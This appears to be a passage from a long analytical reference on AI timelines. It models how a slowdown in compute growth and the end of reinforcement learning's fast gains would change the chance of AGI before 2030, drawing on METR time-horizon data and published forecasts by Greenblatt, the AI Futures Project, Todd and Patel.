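The strongest evidence that algorithmic progress needs compute comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without various inventions and measured how much compute each invention saved. Most inventions saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested, and all the inventions together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

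By contrast, the advantage of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, grew with the level of accuracy required. It needed about eight times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this widening gap to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that the switch to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. Training on more data relative to a model's size, another change whose benefits grow with scale, cut it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains the researchers could reconstruct.

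Much of what looked like yearly algorithmic progress may therefore have come from using existing inventions with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large models that all use the same modern design. The models' algorithms appear to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but their efficiency advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold.

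The 88% figure is limited evidence about the coming years because it depends mostly on one invention from 2017. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the reconstruction stops in 2023 and leaves out RL. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an early one, the improvement was about the same at every scale. If most of the recent inventions also help about equally at every scale, developers can benefit from them without larger training runs.

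In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt thought that most progress in the previous two years had come from algorithms. He guessed that a new model trained with the latest methods but only GPT-4's compute would not be much worse than o3. Few models in service at the time had used much more training compute than GPT-4. This is some evidence that progress can continue while training runs grow slowly, although companies' compute for experiments was growing quickly in those years.

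Researchers might also look for different kinds of algorithms if compute became scarce. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. In this model, if compute stops growing, better algorithms eventually stop helping. But they point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because companies kept making the runs larger. With fixed compute, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories do today. This is plausible, but no leading company has yet had to work this way for long.

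Some of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress is better data. Greenblatt distinguishes writing better filtering code, which resembles other algorithmic research, from buying data or paying people to build RL environments. These purchases depend more on a company's budget than on its experimental compute, so the effect of a compute slowdown depends on its cause. If chips are scarce but money isn't, a laboratory can spend more on data and environments, but if investors withdraw, it will probably have to cut both.

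### Estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year

Forecasters also disagree about how fast algorithms improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, or falls about three- to fourfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a similar 3.5-fold annual drop, but their 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

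More recent data give higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached similar capabilities with different amounts of compute. It reports improvements of 2- to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but warns that the method is unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023–2025.

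MIRI's figure measures how quickly the cost of matching an existing capability falls. Developers who are catching up know that the capability is possible and may be able to copy methods or train on a stronger model's answers. Companies at the frontier don't have these advantages, so 60-fold is probably far too high for them.

The rate has no effect on the 50% result, because in the main model all algorithmic progress slows along with compute. It matters only if some progress would continue without compute growth, as in the last two rows of the table. A fall of 35–50% seems more likely than those rows imply. Companies pay for researchers and experiments from the same budgets, and the largest laboratories already spend most of their research compute on experiments, which suggests that experiments contribute substantially to progress.

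### How long before progress slows?

Greenblatt was also the commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* who expected progress to slow visibly about two or three years after compute growth does. Besides the time companies need to learn how to use larger clusters, he gave two reasons for the delay. He argued that researchers don't quickly run out of improvements to find with the compute they already have, and that companies would get better at using their existing staff and machines if they stopped expanding so fast. He guessed, with low confidence, that if every company stopped hiring and adding compute, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

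Whitfill and colleagues expect a shorter lag. They think algorithmic progress adjusts to a new rate of compute growth within months, though it would take somewhat longer in a slowdown, so they leave the transition out of their main forecast.

In terms of their second equation, the disagreement is about the value of *λ*. If experimental compute has been growing fourfold a year and suddenly stops, the growth rate of algorithms halves after about 0.72/*λ* years. With *λ* = 1, this takes about nine months. Greenblatt's two to three years would require *λ* to be about 0.25 to 0.35, which means that doubling experimental compute would let researchers improve algorithms only 20–30% faster. The long-run forecast depends on the ratio *λ*/*β*, which Whitfill and colleagues take to be about 0.95, and that ratio is compatible with either lag.

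Compute growth is unlikely to stop suddenly. If it falls from fourfold to twofold a year, half of the eventual slowdown in algorithmic progress happens in about seven months with *λ* = 1, or two years with *λ* = 0.3. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that many gains come from using existing algorithms at larger scale, those gains will shrink as soon as training runs grow more slowly, whatever the value of *λ*.

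Laboratories could postpone that by giving training runs a larger share of their compute. Suppose a laboratory's research compute had been growing 3.55-fold a year and now only doubles each year, but its largest training run starts at a tenth of the total and keeps growing at the old rate. In the main model, the growth rate of the time horizon is then less than 30% below its old level in each of the first two years, compared with 45% below if training and experiments slow together. By the end of the second year, training takes almost a third of the compute. If the laboratory continues, compute for experiments grows more and more slowly, which slows algorithmic progress.

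A total lag of one to three years is therefore reasonable. Greenblatt's estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but AI companies can move compute into training, which makes a lag of only a few months unlikely. If compute growth begins to slow in 2028, AI progress would slow visibly between 2029 and 2031. The compute slowdown will probably be gradual at first, so most of its effect on AI progress would come after 2030.

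## How much does the chance before 2030 change if the two slowdowns coincide?

In an illustrative calculation, a compute slowdown in January 2028 lowers the chance of AGI before 2030 from 62% to 38%. If RL's unusually fast gains end in the same month, the chance drops to 28%. It is even lower, at 15%, if those gains had already ended in May 2026. These percentages depend on guesses about what AGI requires.

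### Would they coincide?

The causes of the two slowdowns are probably about two years apart. RL's share of training compute seems to have stopped rising quickly in 2025 or 2026, while growth in AI compute will probably begin to slow around 2028. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR updated its measurements in January 2026, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable part of compute spending. The two slowdowns will coincide only if the gains from RL continue for a year or two after its share stops rising quickly.

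So far the gains from reinforcement learning have lasted, or something else has replaced them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete real research tasks without human help. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. At success rates in this range, the length of task they could manage more than doubled in seven months, faster than the trend before reasoning models.

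METR found similar evidence at another company, Anthropic, where four of its researchers spent 11 weeks studying how fast the models were improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research rather than to RL, though with a lot of uncertainty. METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion.

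Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Their explanation is partly compatible with METR's, because a company can spend more on experiments, data and staff without enlarging its training runs any faster.

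Some of the progress that METR attributes to AI assistance may also be due to RL. Researchers mostly use the models to write and run code, and Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where RL works best. If RL produced the coding agents that now speed up research, it can keep contributing to progress after its direct gains have shrunk.

Progress therefore seems unlikely to have slowed to its old pace in May 2026, at least on tasks that computers can check, although a slowdown may not be visible yet because released models lag behind compute. Most likely, RL's gains will fade first, at some point in the next few years, and progress will slow again some time after compute growth does.

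### How one slowdown could cause the other

An end to RL's gains could disappoint investors and so slow compute growth. AI companies earn much of their money from models that write software, an ability that RL has improved more than most. This ability can be very valuable to OpenAI's own researchers. The median use of coding agents among them in October would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's customer prices, 62% more than in September. When OpenAI asked what they would trade to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.

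Customers will spend more each year only if the models keep improving or many more people use them. If RL's gains ended and nothing replaced them, revenue would probably fall short of the forecasts that justify new data centres. Lenders and shareholders, who now pay for part of the construction, might become less willing to do so. Because companies have already placed many of their orders for 2027, a revenue shortfall that year would mostly reduce compute growth in 2028 and 2029, when the supply of chips and power is likely to tighten anyway.

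A compute slowdown would also hinder RL progress, since developers would have fewer new chips for RL and, if investors caused the slowdown, less money for training environments.

Two things weaken the link between the RL slowdown and the compute slowdown. Some of the expected slowdown in compute growth comes from limits on chip factories and the machines that equip them, which would remain even if RL worked perfectly. Developers who lost the easy gains from RL might also want more compute, because they would have to rely on larger pretraining runs, and they could respond to a weak year by buying more chips if investors still believed those runs would pay off.

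On balance, the end of RL's gains makes a compute slowdown more likely. Suppose each has an even chance of happening by January 2028. If they are independent, the chance of both is 25%. But if the chance of a compute slowdown is 70% when RL's gains end and 30% when they last, the chance of both rises to 35%, even though each is still as likely as before. A forecaster who treats them as independent therefore underestimates the chance of both.

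### Five cases

The calculation below is this reference's own illustration, not a published forecast. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Naam gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours, and using that figure would move the starting point about 0.4 doublings ahead.

The time horizon doubles every four months while RL's gains last and every seven months after they end. These figures are rounded from METR's (2026) estimates of 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 196.5 days (about 6.5 months) for the whole series. Both estimates use a 50% success rate, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar.

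In the illustration, a compute slowdown in January 2028 doubles either doubling time, because Whitfill and colleagues found that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Their web app converts any path of future compute into a path for the time horizon, but their model has no separate term for RL. The illustration adds one crudely, as a sudden change of pace with no delay.

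If both slowdowns begin in January 2028, for example, the 20 months before that date bring five doublings. The next 24 months, at 14 months per doubling, bring another 1.7, for a total of 6.7 by January 2030.

| What happens | Doublings by January 2030 | 80% time horizon in January 2030 | One-work-year tasks (2,000 hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL gains last and compute growth holds | 11.0 | 6,300 hours (about 3 work-years) | Mid-2029 |
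| RL gains last, compute slows in January 2028 | 8.0 | 790 hours (nearly 5 work-months) | Late 2030 |
| RL gains end and compute slows in January 2028 | 6.7 | 330 hours (about 2 work-months) | Early 2033 |
| RL gains ended in May 2026, compute growth holds | 6.3 | 240 hours (about 6 work-weeks) | Late 2031 |
| RL gains ended in May 2026, compute slows in January 2028 | 4.6 | 74 hours (nearly 2 work-weeks) | Mid-2035 |

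Together, the two slowdowns remove fewer doublings than the sum of their separate effects. A compute slowdown alone removes 3.0 doublings by January 2030. An end to RL's gains in January 2028 removes 2.6 if compute growth holds. If both happen, the total loss is 4.3 doublings instead of 5.6, because a compute slowdown has less to remove when progress is already slower.

The order of the scenarios can also depend on the date. In January 2030, models are slightly more advanced if both slowdowns begin in 2028 than if RL's gains ended in 2026 and compute growth held, because they had 20 more months of fast progress. But they reach one-work-year tasks more than a year later, because each doubling takes 14 months after the slowdowns instead of seven. The pace after the slowdown therefore matters more to forecasts for the 2030s than to forecasts for before 2030, which depend more on the early fast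 years.

### From doublings to probabilities

Nobody knows how long a time horizon AGI would require, so these dates are not forecasts of AGI. In this illustration, the required number of doublings is uncertain, and the probability of AGI by January 2030 is the chance that developers have passed that number by then. This is the earlier threshold model, with doublings of the time horizon in place of orders of magnitude of effective compute.

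Suppose the requirement follows a bell curve centred on 9.3 doublings, which takes the horizon from 3.1 hours to one work-year. The standard deviation is five doublings, or a factor of 32 in task length. The range within one standard deviation of the centre runs from about 60 hours to more than 30 work-years, which is wide but hardly excessive. As in the earlier examples, the calculation leaves out the part of the curve below today's level.

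The second version is more optimistic and centres the curve on 5.75 doublings, or one work-month.

| What happens | Chance before 2030, centred on a work-year | Chance before 2030, centred on a work-month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RL gains last and compute growth holds | 62% | 83% |
| RL gains last, compute slows in January 2028 | 38% | 63% |
| RL gains end and compute slows in January 2028 | 28% | 52% |
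| RL gains ended in May 2026, compute growth holds | 25% | 48% |
| RL gains ended in May 2026, compute slows in January 2028 | 15% | 32% |

If compute growth slows in 2028, an end to RL's gains at the same time lowers the chance of AGI before 2030 by about another 10 percentage points. If RL's gains end in May 2026 instead, the chance falls by 23 points under the stricter requirement and 31 under the looser one. If compute growth holds, that earlier end lowers the chance by 37 and 35 points respectively. RL therefore matters most to a forecaster who expects compute to keep growing quickly, because there are then more years in which the faster pace could have led to AGI.

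The causal link between the slowdowns makes RL even more important to the forecast. Suppose each slowdown has an even chance of happening by January 2028, as in the earlier example, and the stricter requirement applies. If the two are independent, the chance of AGI before 2030 is about 50% when RL's gains last and 35% when they end. With the link, these chances become 55% and 32%, because lasting RL gains make continued investment more likely. Someone who learned that RL had stopped working should therefore lower their forecast by more than RL's direct contribution would suggest. The link raises the overall chance only from 42% to 43%.

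### Which assumption matters most?

The distance to AGI matters at least as much as either slowdown. It depends on the choice between a work-month and a work-year, and on how well METR's measure reflects real work. Naam thinks the measure is a poor reflection of real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their staff's use of AI, he calculates that models complete real research tasks with 80% success only if the tasks would take a person up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI or nine at Google. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools.

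In the next table's base case, both slowdowns begin in January 2028 and the requirement centres on a work-year. Each row changes one assumption.

| Changed assumption | Chance before 2030 | Change, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28% | |
| The requirement centres on a work-month | 52% | +24 |
| The horizon starts at 16 minutes, in October 2026 | 6% | −22 |
| RL gains ended in May 2026 | 15% | −13 |
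| RL gains last beyond 2030 | 38% | +10 |
| The standard deviation is three doublings | 19% | −9 |
| Slower compute growth affects progress a year later | 34% | +6 |
| The doubling time after RL's gains end is five months | 33% | +5 |
| The compute slowdown reduces progress by 35%, not half | 32% | +4 |

Starting from 16 minutes while still requiring a full work-year is harsh. METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who already knows the project might finish it several times faster, so a year of METR's tasks may correspond to much less than a year of an expert's work. If a work-month of real research is enough, reaching it from 16 minutes again takes 9.3 doublings. The chance before 2030 is then 52% with no slowdown and 20% with both.

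The illustration assumes a return to a seven-month doubling time, which is probably pessimistic while compute keeps growing at its current rate. If the 2018–2025 relationship between compute and the time horizon holds, today's compute growth alone would double the horizon about every five to six months. But a lasting loss of RL's gains might be worse than the illustration assumes if developers neglected other sources of progress while RL gains were easy to get.

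The gap also narrows with METR's unrounded doubling times of 130.8 and 196.5 days. Assuming compute growth holds, the chance is then 56% if RL's gains last and 29% if they ended in May 2026, a difference of 27 points instead of 37. But the 196.5-day figure covers the whole series, including the recent fast years, so the pace before reasoning models was probably slower.

Several of the assumptions could be too pessimistic at once. Suppose the doubling time rises only to five months when RL's gains end, and the compute slowdown reduces progress by 35% from January 2029. The chance before 2030 is then 62% with no slowdown, 54% with the compute slowdown alone and 46% if RL's gains also end in January 2028, so each slowdown lowers the chance by about eight points. These assumptions fit the evidence on RL's contribution and on delays at least as well as the original ones, and under them, whether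 AGI arrives this decade or much later depends much less on RL.

None of the cases includes AI that speeds up its own development. If the time horizon's growth sped up in proportion to the 1.9-fold acceleration METR found at Anthropic, the horizon would double about every two months. Models would then reach one-work-year tasks around December 2027, before the illustration's compute slowdown begins. This is a very aggressive extrapolation from one company's benchmark scores. Infobae reports that METR thought the true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

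### RL as a one-year shift

The end of RL's gains would matter much less under an explanation Nesov suggested in a 2025 forum discussion. He thought the recent acceleration might have happened because RL compute was rapidly catching up with pretraining compute. Once it had caught up, the time horizon would return to its older trend from a higher starting point. In total, RL would have brought that trend forward by less than a year.

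Each month that the time horizon keeps doubling every four months moves it another three-quarters of a month ahead of the seven-month trend, so a one-year shift takes 16 months. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024. If the faster pace began then, the shift had reached 15 months by May 2026, 20 months later, and will reach two and a half years if the pace lasts until January 2028. "About a year" was a reasonable estimate in 2025 but is now out of date unless part of the acceleration had another cause.

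In the illustration, Nesov's reading is the same as the case in which RL's gains ended in May 2026 and compute growth held, with a 25% chance of AGI before 2030. That is down from 62% for someone who had expected the four-month pace to continue. But a forecast made before the acceleration doesn't have to fall when the acceleration ends. Someone who had always expected the seven-month trend to return would put the chance at 15% without the one-year shift, so RL has added 10 percentage points, or 16 if the requirement centres on a work-month.

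In 2025, Nesov also expected compute to slow because he saw too little sign that companies would build 5-gigawatt sites by 2028. He thought the sites might be built between 2029 and 2031 instead. After adding the one-year shift, he expected models to reach the older trend's 2030 level between 2030 and 2032. At that level, they would complete one-month tasks with 50% success but not 80%. The illustration gives a similar result if RL's gains ended in May 2026 and compute slows in 2028, with models reaching 80% success on one-month tasks in May 2031.

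His doubts about compute now look too pessimistic, given how much capacity OpenAI and Anthropic added in 2026. It is harder to judge whether the shift is a temporary catch-up or a lasting change of pace, because both would have produced fast progress so far and would differ only after RL's share stops rising. The continued progress of 2026 is some evidence against a temporary catch-up, although Anthropic's use of AI in research could have hidden a return to the old trend.

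### Is the time horizon the right measure?

The illustration extends METR's trend far beyond anything METR has measured. A one-work-year task is about 650 times as long as the starting horizon. In all five cases, the horizon at 80% success passes 16 hours, the limit of METR's original tasks, during 2027. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR has since added. These help, but few people will ever spend a year on a test problem so that researchers can time them.

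METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. If both slowdowns begin in 2028, an error of that size would move the chance of AGI before 2030 from 28% to as low as 21% or as high as 36%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR had, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could change as well.

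The same proportional increase in the time horizon may also be harder at some lengths than at others. William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

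The best models crossed that easy stretch at around the time reasoning models appeared, so some of the acceleration that forecasters attribute to RL may come from the task-length scale. If so, the four-month pace overstates how fast the models' abilities grew. Fithian found that for tasks longer than 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of task length. That supports treating each further doubling as equally hard, at least up to the longest tasks in the data.

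A model could complete year-long programming tasks and still not be AGI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports on two of METR's new tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

If AGI depends mainly on judgement of this kind, which is hard to train with RL, the relevant doubling time may never have fallen from seven months to four. Under the work-year requirement, the chance before 2030 would then be about 25% with steady compute growth and 15% with a slowdown in 2028, whether or not RL continues to improve programming. Those figures still assume that judgement and programming started from the same level in May 2026, and METR's tests provide little evidence for that.

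## How much of forecasters' probability before 2030 rests on reinforcement learning?

As much as half of a forecaster's probability of AGI before 2030 can depend on RL if the forecaster extends the time-horizon trend of the past two years in a straight line. The newest forecasts, from November 2026, depend less on further gains from RL and more on AI that speeds up its own development. Few forecasters say how their numbers would change if RL stopped producing gains, so most of what follows about RL is inferred from the trends each forecast extends.

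### Todd's rough odds

Writing for 80,000 Hours in October 2026, Todd put 40% on AI having transformative effects in the next few years, 30% on a medium path in which transformative AI arrives before 2036, and 30% on everything else, including a wait of decades. These probabilities assume no major pause. Todd calls them very rough and says they could easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

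If "the next few years" means before 2030, the first scenario implies a probability of about 12% a year, and the medium path implies about 5% a year from 2030 to 2035. Those six years still contain half of the probability that remains at the start of 2030. The chance that such AI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't arrived already, falls only from about 15% to about 11%.

Even that drop is uncertain. The fast scenario includes forecasters who expect AI to take over coding between 2027 and 2030 and to surpass human experts one to three years later, so some of the 40% may belong after 2030. If 25 percentage points moved from the fast scenario to the medium one, the annual probability would rise after 2030 instead of dropping, from about 5% to 9%.

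The drop is also about as large as a compute slowdown alone would cause. Todd thinks that if compute grows only 50% a year, two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace will take three to five years. If growth in the research workforce also slows sharply, it could take five to seven. If every level of effective compute is equally likely to be enough for AGI, 12% a year would fall to 5–8% in the first case and 3.5–5% in the second. His 5% therefore leaves little room for an extra drop from RL.

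RL matters more to Todd's 40%. He lists it as one of four drivers of progress, and one of his arguments extends the faster time-horizon trend that began in 2024. On that trend, models would go from three-hour tasks at 80% reliability in September 2026 to month-long tasks in 2028. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, they would reach month-long tasks in early 2030.

Todd's other arguments depend less directly on RL. AI revenue has grown more than threefold a year since 2022, well before reasoning models appeared, and would reach $10 trillion around 2030 if that continued. But the growth rate rose from threefold in 2024 to 5.5-fold in 2026, as RL made coding agents useful, so a forecast that uses the recent rate also depends on RL. Todd gives no separate odds of AGI before 2030 if RL's gains end early.

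### How the AI Futures Project's model works

The most detailed public model comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, forecasts several milestones in place of a single date for AGI:

- An automated coder can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers.
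- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the closest of the three to AGI as defined here.

The modellers start with the trend in METR's time horizons. They convert it from a trend over time into a trend over effective compute, then extend it to the horizon they think an automated coder needs to estimate how much effective compute that milestone requires. The required horizon is a very uncertain guess. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, uses roughly 125 years of human work, while Kokotajlo uses less.

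The model then simulates how quickly a leading company would reach that level. It takes forecasts of the company's compute and staff, and divides the compute in fixed shares between training, experiments and running AI coders. Better AI automates more of the coding, which lets researchers run more experiments. Later, AI also improves the choice of experiments. Both effects make algorithms improve faster, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. The modellers repeat the simulation with many parameter values to produce a distribution of timelines.

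The simulation assumes that growth in both compute and staff slows in later years. With typical parameter values, the modellers' earlier model for *AI 2027* predicted a "superhuman coder", a more demanding version of the automated coder, in January 2027, while the new model predicted it in December 2031. The modellers attribute about one of those five years to slower growth in compute and staff, and about another to treating experiments as a separate input that can hold research back.

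Reinforcement learning affects the model's result through the slope of METR's trend, which has been steeper since 2024. The model has no separate term for reinforcement learning.

### Four years from one change of slope

Kokotajlo tested how much that slope matters. In the model, he and Lifland prefer to assume that each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last, because AI that outperforms people on tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. Under this assumption, with Kokotajlo's parameters, the automated coder arrives in 2029. With exponential growth instead, the coder arrives in 2034, or in 2030 if the time horizon doubles every four months, the rate of the RL era.

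The faster trend therefore moves the median about four years earlier. Suppose the waiting time for an automated coder has a lognormal distribution about as wide as the early part of Lifland's forecast, with a median of mid-2030 under the fast trend and mid-2034 under the slower one. The chance of an automated coder before 2030 would then be about 46% under the fast trend, falling to 25% under the slower one. If AGI follows a year after the automated coder, its chance before 2030 would fall from 36% to 18%. So about half of either probability would depend on the faster trend, and on RL to the extent that RL caused it.

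This is an illustration, and it overstates how much Kokotajlo's own forecast depended on RL. In December 2025 he thought the scaling of RL was a plausible cause of the recent speed-up, and that this scaling couldn't continue once RL made up most of training compute. He expected progress to return towards its long-run average at about that point, and thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. His forecast relied more on the assumption that doublings become easier. He also doubted whether he should keep the other parameters fixed when he changed the shape of the trend.

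After allowing for things the model leaves out, Kokotajlo put his median at 2030 for the automated coder and 2031 for the superhuman researcher, and gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes. He also allowed for the possibility that training data, such as tasks for RL, could become scarce where models can't generate reliable data of their own.

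### The forecasts moved earlier in 2026

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates have moved both earlier and later since *AI 2027*, as the table shows. The milestones differ between rows, so only some of the changes are directly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | Starting point |
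| December 2025 | Automated coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 | A corrected model of how AI speeds up research |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount | New evidence since December |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 | Small change, with new methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives late 2029 as Kokotajlo's previous median for the automated coder, so he moved it by about a year and a half. In December he had said two things would shorten his timelines: benchmark trends continuing at the same pace, and AI revenue growing at least fourfold in 2026. Both have since happened, though revenue figures for most of the year came after the April revision.

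In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed how the model sets the requirement for an automated coder. They still used time horizons but added AI revenue and coding uplift, which is how much faster engineers at AI companies work with AI's help. They thought time horizons had serious weaknesses because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

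Their preferred measure was coding uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies coders' productivity. They subtracted 1 from it, so that no help counts as zero, and assumed that the result keeps doubling at a steady rate. According to 80,000 Hours, they estimated that AI had roughly doubled coders' productivity and would raise it 20-fold in 2028 if the trend held. That implies that uplift minus 1 doubles about every five or six months. The new measure doesn't depend directly on METR's trend, but the forecast still depends indirectly on RL because the coding agents that produce the uplift were trained with it.

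The November change was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. The Kokotajlo distribution that Ord reproduced earlier in the year had a median of 2030 for the same milestone.

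METR's report was the biggest reason. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Their August forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's parameters.

They then extrapolated from the new evidence in several ways. If AI's research judgement kept improving at its recent rate, a superhuman researcher would arrive in July or September 2027. Extrapolating from employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Among the simulations in their model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date was February 2027. But a model that assigned such a low probability to the observed acceleration may be wrong in other ways too, and keeping only the matching simulations selects its most extreme ones. When they also required the acceleration to have been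 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates became later.

### Does the 2027 forecast need RL?

A compute slowdown in 2028 would come too late to affect a forecast for 2027. Reinforcement learning (RL) still matters to that forecast, because METR measured the acceleration against a period that RL had already made faster. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by Mowshowitz, the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, which includes the releases of o1 and o3 and most of the early growth in RL compute.

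Suppose RL's gains ended and the underlying doubling time of the time horizon rose from four months to seven. If AI assistance still made progress 1.7 times as fast, the horizon would double about every four months. If RL's gains lasted, the same assistance would shorten the doubling time to about two and a third months. On these assumptions, AI assistance could make up for the loss of RL's gains, but progress would be only as fast as it was before the latest acceleration, and a superhuman researcher in 2027 would be much less likely. Lifland and colleagues do not publish such a case, and time horizons may not speed up by the same proportion as benchmark scores.

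The size of the acceleration is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz notes that data from Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with the Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. In his view, data from unreleased models rule this out, and adding them raised the estimated total speed-up, including the part not caused by AI, from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real tasks its agents complete at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied.

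In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks much of the November change corrected earlier mistakes, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months.

### How Patel's forecast came to depend more on RL

Reinforcement learning (RL) played almost no part in Dwarkesh Patel's version of "this decade or bust", which rested on the growth of training compute. In June 2025, Patel doubted that RL would soon produce good agents for general computer work. He argued that a model might have to work for two hours before its success could be checked, and that there was little suitable data to pretrain it on.

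In November 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) forecast that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier that year, Patel would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind partly because of METR's report and partly because of AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics. He expects similar progress in AI research, which would then produce many years' worth of advances in one year.

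RL works best on those tasks, so Patel's new forecast depends on RL more than his old one did, at least until AI research is automated. He still has his earlier doubts about on-the-job learning. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) maintains that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. But he thinks AI could automate AI research before it has the abilities needed for most other jobs.

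If AI research is automated in the next couple of years, that will happen before fast compute growth ends. Otherwise, his 2025 argument about compute still gives a reason to expect slower progress in the 2030s.

### Greenblatt's test of the RL scale-up

Ryan Greenblatt came closer than most forecasters to making a testable prediction about scaling up RL. At the start of 2025, he thought there were reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check. He thought the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August if companies greatly expanded RL and made their larger training runs work.

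Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. The 2025 rate was about 50% faster than the historical pace, but the large increases in RL compute had not produced any very large jumps. He concluded that AGI was further away than the more aggressive arguments had suggested.

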